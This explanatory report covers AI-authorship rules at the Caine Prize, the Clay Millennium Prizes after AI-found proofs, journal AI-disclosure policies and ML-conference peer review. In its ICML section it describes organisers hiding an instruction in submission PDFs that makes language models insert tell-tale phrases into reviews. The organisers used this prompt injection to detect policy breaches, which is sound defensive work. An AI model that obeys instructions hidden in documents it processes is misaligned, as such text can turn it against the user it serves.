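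Some commentators thought detection was the wrong thing to argue about. Geeska's essay argued that the Commonwealth affair revealed less about AI than about metropolitan readers' habit of expecting writing from the South to sound "opaque, excessive, and primitive". If that is right, judges may reward an ornate style that language models can easily produce, and writers who naturally use that style will look suspicious. Aromolaran (2026), in *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?*, went further, writing that African literature had yet to rethink its old assumptions about authenticity.

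### Caine's new AI policy

The Caine Prize wrote its AI rule after the dispute. Entries for 2027 opened on 23 November and close on 25 January, according to Opportunities For Africans' *The Caine Prize Award 2027 for African Writing (£10,000 Cash Prize)* (2026). Publishers must now make an AI declaration for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make one too. The judges get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize has promised to publish its process for reviewing them.

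*Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, summarises the main terms of the prize's AI policy. AI-generated text is ineligible even if the writer edited or rewrote it. The ban extends to stories translated by AI, but writers may use grammar and spelling tools. Nobody at the prize may run a story through an AI detector without the writer's consent.

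The Caine Prize's human-authorship rule is clearer on one point than the Oscars' condition for screenplays. A script that a writer spent months reworking from a machine's draft may or may not count as "human-authored" for the Oscars, but a story written that way cannot be entered for the Caine Prize. This also makes the Caine rule harder to enforce. Once a writer has replaced every sentence of a generated draft, neither a detector nor a reader is likely to find the original in the published story. Only the early files would reveal it, and the writer decides which of those to keep.

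The declarations matter mainly if a problem emerges later. A publisher can do little more than pass on what the writer told it, and a dishonest writer will sign a false declaration. But signing one is a breach in itself, and easier to act on than a dispute about what "original" means. The studio's assurance and its later admission were enough for the Indie Game Awards to withdraw their prizes from *Clair Obscur*.

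The consent clause gives writers limited protection. The prize will ask before it scans a story, but journalists and readers can scan the published stories without asking. A shortlisted writer who refuses a scan after an accusation will also look as if she has something to hide. The clause does prevent the prize from routinely scanning every entry without the writers' knowledge, which would produce false alarms about people nobody had accused.

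Other organisers have set different rules. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival prohibits using language models to generate, edit, revise or summarise any part of a submission. The writer Kevin Jared Hosein, a judge of the festival's story contest, was among those who urged people to trust their own eyes about Nazir. He pointed out that Nazir had admitted to an AI-altered author photograph, but that is weak evidence about who wrote the story.

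### Prizes that admit AI

A prize can avoid such accusations by allowing AI, but readers can then no longer take the award as a sign that the named author wrote the story. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award has accepted machine-made entries since its early years. In 2016, a story that researchers had produced with a program passed the first round of judging. Only 11 of about 1,450 entries that year involved AI. In a more recent round, 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) were reportedly made partly with AI. France's Prix Pascal also accepts work made with AI.

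The Japanese figure is interesting to organisers elsewhere because entrants to a contest that welcomes AI have little reason to hide using it. Such a contest also attracts people who use AI, so the figure cannot be applied directly to the Commonwealth prize, but it shows how quickly AI use has spread where entrants can admit it freely. The Commonwealth review looked at five stories, whereas about 390 would be involved if even a twentieth of the prize's 7,806 entrants had used AI to write theirs.

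## The Millennium Prizes: mathematical proofs found by AI

Two famous mathematical proofs appeared in the autumn of 2026. The people who released them announced AI's part in the work, and computers confirmed that the proofs were correct. Nobody had to investigate whether AI was used, as the Caine Prize's trustees did when they needed a month and a forensic investigator to decide whether a writer had used it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each proof, and it now has to decide what the money should reward.

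The financier Landon T. Clay and the mathematician Arthur Jaffe founded the Clay Mathematics Institute in 1998, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In 2000 the Institute set aside $7 million for seven unsolved problems: the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Navier–Stokes problem and a problem in quantum Yang–Mills theory. The Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* collects the official descriptions, which leading mathematicians wrote. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was the only solution before 2026.

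### The rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current rules for the Millennium Prizes date from September 2018, four years before ChatGPT. They do not mention AI or require that a person find the proof. *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for a prize. The solution must answer the questions in the official description, it must be published in a "Qualifying Outlet", at least two years must have passed since publication, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it.

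A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a process for experts in the field to verify the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute may relax these requirements if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* warns that authors cannot send their solutions to the Institute, and that the Institute will not offer any guidance beyond the rules. The Institute follows the field itself, assuming that a plausible solution would be almost impossible to miss.

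To judge whether mathematicians accept a solution, the Institute may look at the articles, books and conferences that discuss it and the awards it has won. If the Institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, and decides after the committee reports.

The prize can go to one person, to several solvers or their heirs, or to nobody. The Institute's directors and scientific advisers cannot receive it while they serve, and neither can people with certain close ties to the Institute, as defined by reference to US tax law. The Institute must also consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If it does, the Institute may mention the earlier work in the citation or include its author in the award. Perelman turned down the million dollars, objecting that the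 Institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

### Two proofs in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit, or "blow up", in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents, exchanging messages as they worked, found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. For this problem, the Institute's rules give equal weight to a proof of blow-up and a proof that fluids always stay smooth.

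OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official description of the problem allows this, but Scientific American pointed out that many experts imagined the problem without a force, and that some might see the solution as a loophole. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* still counted the problem as resolved. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-assisted argument for blowup with no outside force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao classed it as a readable but incomplete proof. If mathematicians can complete it, the loophole will no longer matter to the mathematics, though it could still matter to the choice of winner. The Institute's test is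 the official description, which OpenAI's proof met ten weeks before Buckmaster and Alpöge released their argument.

On the same day, Alpöge released a complete proof of a different prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge described a collaboration of roughly six weeks, for which he proposed the initial strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that he published no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead published about 17 million lines of Lean code.

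Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians or AI models write proofs as code. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A proof that passes is correct if the kernel has no relevant bug and the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians have in mind, so readers don't need to trust the author or understand the argument.

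The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed both conditions within a day. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

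### Correct, but not yet understood

Checking a proof in this way does not explain why the theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the Riemann proof and found no errors. He also began writing a guide to it with the help of Claude and two other AI tools. The public version of 22 November, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), has 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright.

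Mathematicians had seen a milder version of this gap before. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, according to Lean (2026). Scholze, however, could discuss his argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has yet published a complete explanation that a number theorist could read.

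OpenAI published a written proof of its Navier–Stokes result alongside the Lean code. Torres reports that three researchers, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, showed that the two do not correspond. The theorem is still certain, because the Lean proof establishes it. But a journal would presumably print the written argument, and its referees would have to read it closely themselves, because the computer check does not cover it.

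### The Institute's two statements

The Clay Mathematics Institute first responded on 10 September, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It recognised the excitement and hoped that analysing the new ideas would bring waves of human understanding. Its fuller statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), followed on 4 December. The *Update* calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It concedes that the rules date from a time when computers and formal proof checking were far less developed, but maintains that their principles remain valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It also defends the unhurried pace of the process. It announces no change to the rules and does not discuss who might win.

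The rules require general acceptance and never use the word "understanding". For most of the history of mathematics the difference hardly mattered, because experts accepted a long proof after enough of them had worked through it. Lean lets them accept a proof that none of them has followed. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta* predicted on 20 November that this would probably happen with the Riemann hypothesis if the code passed its checks. The code passed the next day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in it.

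On a literal reading of the rules, the Riemann proof may be well on its way to general acceptance. The December statement suggests that the Institute reads them differently and will want mathematicians to understand the proof first. It is entitled to do so, since it alone interprets the rules, but nobody has defined what counts as understanding. It is unclear whether it would be enough for a dozen specialists to each understand one part of the proof and trust the others for the rest, as already happens with some very long proofs by humans. The Institute may consult evidence such as articles and conferences, but these show how much mathematicians discuss a proof, which is only a rough guide to how well they understand it.

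This condition is very different from the Oscars' requirement of a human-authored screenplay, because a proof produced entirely by a machine could meet the condition once people had mastered the argument.

### What the prize should reward

The simplest policy would be to pay for a correct solution, whoever or whatever found it. The problems are precise questions, and a computer can now confirm an answer in a day. Two more years of scrutiny will add almost nothing to anyone's confidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many mathematicians have also said they don't care where a proof comes from. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* recounts a conversation at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, where a group of them agreed that it made no difference whether a human or a computer solved their favourite open problem. But they "just wanted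 to read the proof", and reading the Riemann proof would mean reading 17 million lines of code.

A million dollars is also a weak incentive for the companies now solving the problems. The Daily Baltic cited an estimate that the computing and electricity for the Navier–Stokes proof cost at least $10 million. OpenAI wrote that it did "not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result", and that its goal was to report on the progress of its models. The rules contain no procedure for claiming a prize, so the Institute could still consider the proof. OpenAI did not say whether its researchers would accept an award.

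The Institute's statements favour rewarding human understanding. One argument for this is that people who work on a hard problem for decades tend to develop methods that are useful elsewhere, and the Institute hoped for such methods when it chose the seven problems. A bare "yes" to the Riemann hypothesis is valuable because it establishes the many theorems that mathematicians have proved by assuming the hypothesis. But it gives them no new tools until somebody extracts the ideas from the code.

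The Clay Mathematics Institute's own history, however, only partly supports its position. In 2003 it listed three aims for the prizes: to recognise historic achievements, to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, and to stress the importance of working on the hardest ones. The December statement repeats these aims almost word for word. Understanding is not one of them, and the statement mentions it only in the next paragraph.

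Rewarding understanding would also raise the question of whom to pay. The rule about earlier work covers insights published before a solution, not explanations published afterwards. Suppose a number theorist spends three years turning Alpöge's code into a 600-page book that her colleagues can follow. She would have supplied what the Institute says it is waiting for, but under the rules the prize would probably still go to Alpöge. She could argue that her book is the first published solution and the code merely an earlier insight. The rules do not clearly exclude that argument, but few mathematicians would think it fair to Alpöge. AI may also write much of the book, as Rubinstein's guide already suggests.

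Others want to credit the people whose ideas the AI used. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster insisted the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa should get the credit for the key ideas behind the blowup results that use an outside force. He wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most famous award in mathematics. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the rule about earlier work and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the Institute cannot give it to an AI.

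The rules partly support this, but their wording about including the author of earlier work "in the award" seems to assume that somebody else is receiving it for the solution. If nobody at OpenAI accepted a share, the Institute would have to interpret the wording loosely to pay only Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach is much harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described that proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so a fair list of contributors might include hundreds of people.

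### Decisions left to the Institute

The two-year waiting period is the firmest part of the rules. Even if the Institute counted OpenAI's own release as publication, it could not award the Navier–Stokes prize before September 2028 or the Riemann hypothesis prize before November 2028. The actual dates will probably be later, because the two years begin only when a qualifying outlet publishes the solution, and a journal would have to find referees for 17 million lines of code or wait for a readable paper. The Institute could avoid this delay by relaxing its requirements for the outlet, and after the Lean checks it could easily find experts to advise that the proof is correct. To shorten the two years, it would have to change the rules, which it can also do at its sole discretion.

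It is less clear who counts as the solver. Alpöge worked with a program and put his name to the result, so the rules would allow him to win. The Navier–Stokes paper lists OpenAI as its author but describes the proof as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted. Journals refuse to list AI programs as authors, and the Institute would have to decide whether the staff who launched and steered the agents had solved the problem. According to the Daily Baltic, the mathematicians who coordinated the work did not contribute as subject experts.

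There is also a dispute about where some of the ideas came from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products while working on a related problem about fluids. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely, and outsiders have no way to check.

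If the Institute cannot determine whether a solution is correct, who should get credit for it or whether an award is appropriate, it may decide not to award a prize. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after another two years. Its decisions are final, it does not explain them to people whose solutions it has evaluated, and it normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

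## Academic journals: disclosure of AI use by authors

A journal that received one of the 2026 proofs would ask the authors how they had used AI, though the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules do not require this disclosure. Most journals now refuse to list an AI program as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and require the human authors to report their use of AI. Authors can therefore get a great deal of help from AI if they disclose it and accept responsibility for the result.

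Several researchers have measured how many authors comply with journals' disclosure rules, and at most of the journals they studied, very few do. Nobody has measured compliance for literary or film prizes.

### From the first statements to the 2026 Recommendations

Within months of ChatGPT's release, some researchers had named it as a coauthor. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, objected that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. COPE asked authors who used AI for writing, images or data to report it in the methods section or somewhere similar. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement, which its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* dates to February 2023.

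The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same position that year. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires authors to contribute substantially to the research, draft or critically review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A program that designs an experiment and drafts the article arguably meets the first two conditions. It fails the last, as would a more capable program, because a journal cannot hold either accountable for an error.

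*Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, a table of early policies, lists the *Science* journals' original rule as "AI-generated text is not allowed". The editors changed the policy later in 2023, and authors may now use AI to help with writing if they declare it (He and Bu, 2025, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*).

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its Recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask authors at submission whether they used language models, chatbots, image creators or similar tools to produce the work. Authors who did must describe how in the paper and in the cover letter, which normally only the editors see. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and help with data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods. Authors must check AI output for errors and may not cite it as a primary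 source. Failure to disclose may call for corrective action, and editors may treat it as misconduct "in some circumstances", which the section does not specify.

The section contains no exemptions. On a plain reading, an author who asks a chatbot to correct her commas must report it twice.

### The survey of 5,114 journals

The largest study of these rules, by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025 and sorted them with the help of language models. Of these journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 prohibited AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals had adopted a disclosure rule.

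One of the 27 was the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most prestigious journals in its field, which did "not consider papers generated using AI products". If that policy still stands, Alpöge would have to publish his proof of the Riemann hypothesis elsewhere to satisfy the Clay Institute. Of the two permissive journals, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* did not ask about AI because its office could not screen for it consistently. The other, a journal of environmental economics, left disclosure optional but held authors solely responsible for any errors AI introduced, which makes its policy a responsibility rule.

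He and Bu then estimated the amount of AI writing in 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. The estimate rose from 2023 in journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in the others. If policies made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 72% of the time.

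This result reflects less badly on the policies than the paper's title suggests. Almost all the journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect their policies to slow the growth in AI use. He and Bu also doubt that the policies aim to prevent it. They did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the journals they counted as having one may have had none for most of the period.

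Their count of disclosures is a better test. They obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and searched for statements that the authors had used AI for writing. A language model then discarded passages about other uses, such as experiments on AI. They found 76 disclosures, or about 0.1% of the papers. The rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. This evidence is rough because there are so few cases, but it gives no sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose.

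### How the estimate works

To estimate AI use, He and Bu used a method developed by Liang and colleagues, which treats a large batch of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing. If α is the AI share, the expected frequency of each word is

(1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text.

Language models use some adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", far more than people do. If "pivotal" made up one in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and ten in every 1,000 in AI abstracts, a month's abstracts with 2.8 per 1,000 would best fit a 20% AI share. He and Bu applied this reasoning to all the adjectives at once and chose the AI share, α, that made the observed counts most likely.

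They checked the trend in three other ways. Counting 110 words typical of AI gave nearly the same curve (a correlation of 0.94), as did measuring how far word frequencies had departed from their earlier trend (0.98). Both checks rely on vocabulary, as the main method does, so they could share its flaws. Results from ZeroGPT, a commercial AI detector, matched the trend less closely (0.66) on a sample of 30 abstracts a month.

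The method applies only to groups of papers. It cannot identify which authors used AI, so nobody can use it to check whether those authors disclosed it. It also cannot distinguish abstracts that a chatbot drafted from those where it only polished the English. Authors who use words like "pivotal" more often because they have read other people's AI-polished papers would also raise the estimate.

He and Bu calculated that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. The ratio is rough because it divides an estimated share of AI content, about 17%, by the share of papers with a disclosure. If many authors used AI for only part of an abstract, more than 17% of papers involved AI and the true ratio is higher. But some of the 40 may have involved only light AI editing that journals did not expect authors to report.

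### Detected use and declared use

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) could be a closer comparison because it requires disclosure and ran an AI detector, Pangram, on its own submissions. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release. Like He and Bu's method, Pangram could not distinguish generated text from translation or editing.

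In the first half of 2025, a detector of AI-generated text flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts, while authors declared AI use in only 9% of submissions. Even if every declaration came from an author with a flagged abstract, three out of four flagged authors did not disclose AI use. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, likewise reports that fewer than 25% disclosed it.

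The AACR's gap is about four to one, much smaller than He and Bu's 40 to one. One likely reason is that the AACR counted disclosures authors made to the journal, while He and Bu counted disclosures readers could find in print.

The *JAMA* Network, a group of medical journals, has asked authors directly about AI use since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 submissions. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Two later research letters on the *JAMA* Network and *BMJ* journals reported rates of 3.3% to 5.7%, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

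Engineering journals have a similar disclosure rate. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) studied a random sample of full texts, including paywalled articles, weighted to represent 1.8 million papers. In 2025, 3.7% of articles disclosed AI help with writing, up from none, and four in five of these disclosures came from one publisher. The difference is probably due to how that publisher asks about AI use, since its authors are unlikely to be so much more honest than everyone else.

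Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In some of the ICLR statements, authors report using no AI, so the 64% figure overstates admitted use. The figures still show that a disclosure rule can produce a high response rate, at least in a field whose members build AI tools.

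| Study | Papers | With a disclosure | Where authors disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Highly ranked journals, all fields, from 2023 | 0.1% | In the paper |
| Cokyasar | Engineering journals, 2025 | 3.7% | In the paper |
| Perlis and colleagues | *JAMA* Network submissions, 2023–25 | 2.7% | In answer to a question at submission |
| AACR's own figures | Cancer journal submissions, first half of 2025 | 9% | To the journal |
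| Mohapatra and Pruthi | EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | 40% | In the paper |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR 2026, submitted papers | 64% (some report no use) | In the paper |

### Why authors stay silent

The simplest explanation is that authors do not know what to report. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% of whom were unclear about what they should disclose. One respondent admitted to making AI use undetectable because of this uncertainty. Only 36% kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would struggle to give an accurate account.

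Disclosure policies often give authors little help. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure rules, most of them borrowed from the field's large societies. None of the societies specified what details a statement should contain, and they had revised their policies only slightly since 2023. Authors at the conferences mostly disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, while the 109 researchers they surveyed thought it more important to disclose help with hypotheses and research design.

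At an editors' panel reported in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Glickman said that after many exchanges with a program, even an honest author may struggle to separate her own reasoning from the program's suggestions.

Confusion is a less likely explanation for the *JAMA* Network's figures, because its authors had to answer a question that expressly covered editing. Some probably feared the consequences of saying yes. In the Oxford University Press survey, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and some evidence suggests that readers do trust work less when AI use is disclosed. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), many researchers equate using AI with plagiarism, so they try to hide it. The article's author, who owns an editing company, reports a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts. The article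 adds that some authors know publishers rarely check and are willing to take the risk.

He and Bu attribute part of the failure to disclose AI use to a "cautious approach" while norms are unsettled. Glynn, a critic quoted in The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, called it "a lie". That seems fair for an author who denies using AI when asked directly, after a chatbot has rewritten her paper, but harsh for one whose journal exempts "light editing" without defining it. Glynn also wanted publishers to remove that ambiguity.

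### The case for a rule that few follow

One reason journals give for requiring disclosure, which holds even if most authors don't comply today, is that it helps with later corrections. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, wants authors to report AI tools in the methods section like any other research instrument. If a particular model turned out to have miscoded interview transcripts in one language, editors could look up the papers that named it and ask their authors to redo the analysis. This works only for papers that disclosed the model, but without a rule hardly any would.

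A false answer also gives editors grounds to act if they later find fabricated citations in a paper, much as a false declaration would for the Caine Prize.

Disclosure policies may also work by changing expectations. He and Bu, whose results look least favorable to the journals, think policies may be leading some researchers who use AI to declare it. Disclosures have risen in every study that tracked them over time, but so has AI use. Cokyasar cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 84% of researchers used AI in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. At the *JAMA* Network's rate of increase, declarations would take decades to reach that level.

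### One standard for all journals

COPE, the International Science Council, the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy are supporting an attempt to write a single disclosure standard. The project began with a public consultation in December 2025, according to *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026). A second consultation ran from July to October 2026, and a third, on a draft "Vancouver Standard", is due to continue into early 2027.

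*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposals for the second consultation. Authors would have to disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, they would ask whether a colleague in their field would reasonably need to know about it to understand the research or judge its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting would generally be exempt, although repeated minor uses could together require disclosure. A list of 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing, would give authors a common vocabulary.

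The exemption departs from the ICMJE's rule. Half of the AI use declared to the *JAMA* Network was for language and editing, and much of it might no longer need declaring, so disclosure rates could fall without anyone becoming less honest. The exemption would also make enforcement harder, because an editor who found AI prose in a paper would have to show that the program had done more than polish it.

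Another proposal would make breaches easier to prove. When a paper has no AI statement, its authors may have used no AI, used it trivially, hidden their use or never thought about it. Weaver and colleagues ask whether journals should require a statement from all authors, including those with nothing to report, as many already do for conflicts of interest. An author who hid substantial use would then have to publish a false statement. The group does not want the standard to become a "policing instrument", and it acknowledges that the requirement could burden authors and stigmatise AI.

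At a meeting of researchers in Vancouver in May 2026, the organisers proposed that authors should disclose AI-generated ideas even if they used none of them. Dozens of attendees walked to a sign marked "strongly disagree" and a few stood by "strongly agree", according to a passage quoted on the page for Jones (2026), *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*. Adya Misra, also quoted there, thought readers needed to know only that the authors had used AI and took responsibility for the work.

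Publishers have meanwhile kept revising their rules. Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in September 2026 and expects authors to be open about any "significant" use of AI, and PLOS Medicine (2026) announced changes to its policy on 2 December. For now, if one journal rejects a paper, its author may have to tell the next journal about AI use that the first did not ask about.

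## Machine-learning conferences: peer reviews written with AI

Journals ask authors how they used AI, and machine-learning conferences also have rules on reviewers' use of it. In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced that it had caught 506 reviewers using language models after they had agreed not to. It rejected 497 papers as a result.

### Who reviews the papers

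In machine learning, conferences serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other sciences. Researchers submit finished papers by a deadline, other researchers review them, and the organisers publish those they accept. ICML's fact sheet for 2026 lists 24,661 submissions to the main track and 6,552 acceptances, or about 27%.

ICML's reviewers are volunteers, and it finds enough of them by requiring authors to review. Each paper's authors must nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer", and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to organise. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains these duties and warns that reviewers who neglect them may lose all their own papers. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a volunteer who oversaw the reviews of a batch of papers describes how hard it was to take time for the work from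 weekends and a day job.

A reviewer can paste a paper into a chatbot and get a plausible review within a minute. Authors object because they submitted their work to be judged by an expert. Submissions are also confidential, and a reviewer who pastes one into a chatbot may be giving unpublished ideas to a company that keeps the text or trains models on it.

### Three conferences, three approaches

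ICML's program chairs, who run its reviewing, surveyed past reviewers before writing the 2026 rule. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban on AI when they reviewed, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some use. About half said that, as authors, they would insist on reviewers who used none. Only 74 people responded, so the percentages are rough, but they suggested that one rule was unlikely to please everybody.

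ICML wrote two policies on reviewers' use of AI. Policy A prohibits it, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spellcheckers. Policy B lets reviewers ask a model to explain a concept, find related work or polish their prose, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could require Policy A for their papers, and any reviewer who was an author of such a paper had to be willing to follow it too. The chairs did not assign Policy A to any reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B.

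The chairs admitted that they could not realistically enforce parts of Policy B, such as the requirement that reviewers use only services that do not train on their uploads. Allowing polishing also ruled out AI detectors that can flag text a chatbot only polished.

NeurIPS, another of the field's largest conferences, told reviewers in 2025 not to share submissions with "any LLMs" (large language models). The NeurIPS (2026) handbook bars only "unsanctioned" LLMs. In 2026 the conference also tested a model built into its reviewing site. It randomly assigned consenting reviewers to review each paper unaided, with the model and little guidance, or with the model and more structured guidance. NeurIPS logged every exchange, and area chairs (the volunteers who oversee groups of reviews) rated the results without knowing which reviewers had help.

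The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let reviewers use language models under its 2026 policy if they disclosed it and took responsibility for any falsehoods. Having a model write the whole review could still breach the conference's code of ethics, especially if the reviewer broke confidentiality to do it. Possible penalties included desk rejection of everything the reviewer had submitted, meaning that organisers would reject the papers without completing their review.

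### The phrases hidden in ICML's papers

ICML's organisers hid an instruction from human readers in the PDF of every submission. It told any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who copied the model's answer into the review form would usually copy the phrases too. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

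Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the check found that reviewers under Policy A had broken the rules in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. A person inspected every flagged review, partly to clear anyone who had noticed the hidden text and was only pointing it out. The organisers deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

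The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 of the 506 offenders, who were the papers' reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost no papers this way. The organisers got this wrong in the first version of the announcement and corrected it eight days later. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds a longer-lasting penalty. The conference records the names of people who break its rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

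The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. A good AI detector would be far more likely to make such a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000 and the organisers ran it on 40,000 honest reviews, they would expect four false accusations. The organisers' figure covers only the chance that a human reviewer happened to write the phrases. The manual checks were meant to catch other mistakes.

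Agarwal and colleagues thanked the reviewers who had written to admit the violation. They reported no appeals. The reviewers' co-authors probably had the best grounds for complaint. A doctoral student could lose a paper because a colleague had pasted in an AI-written review of somebody else's work, although the authors had chosen which colleague would review. Deleting 795 reviews also affected other researchers, because some area chairs had to look for replacements.

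### One review in five at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders were able to examine them in November 2025. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detector on about 70,000 reviews of 19,000 papers. The detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

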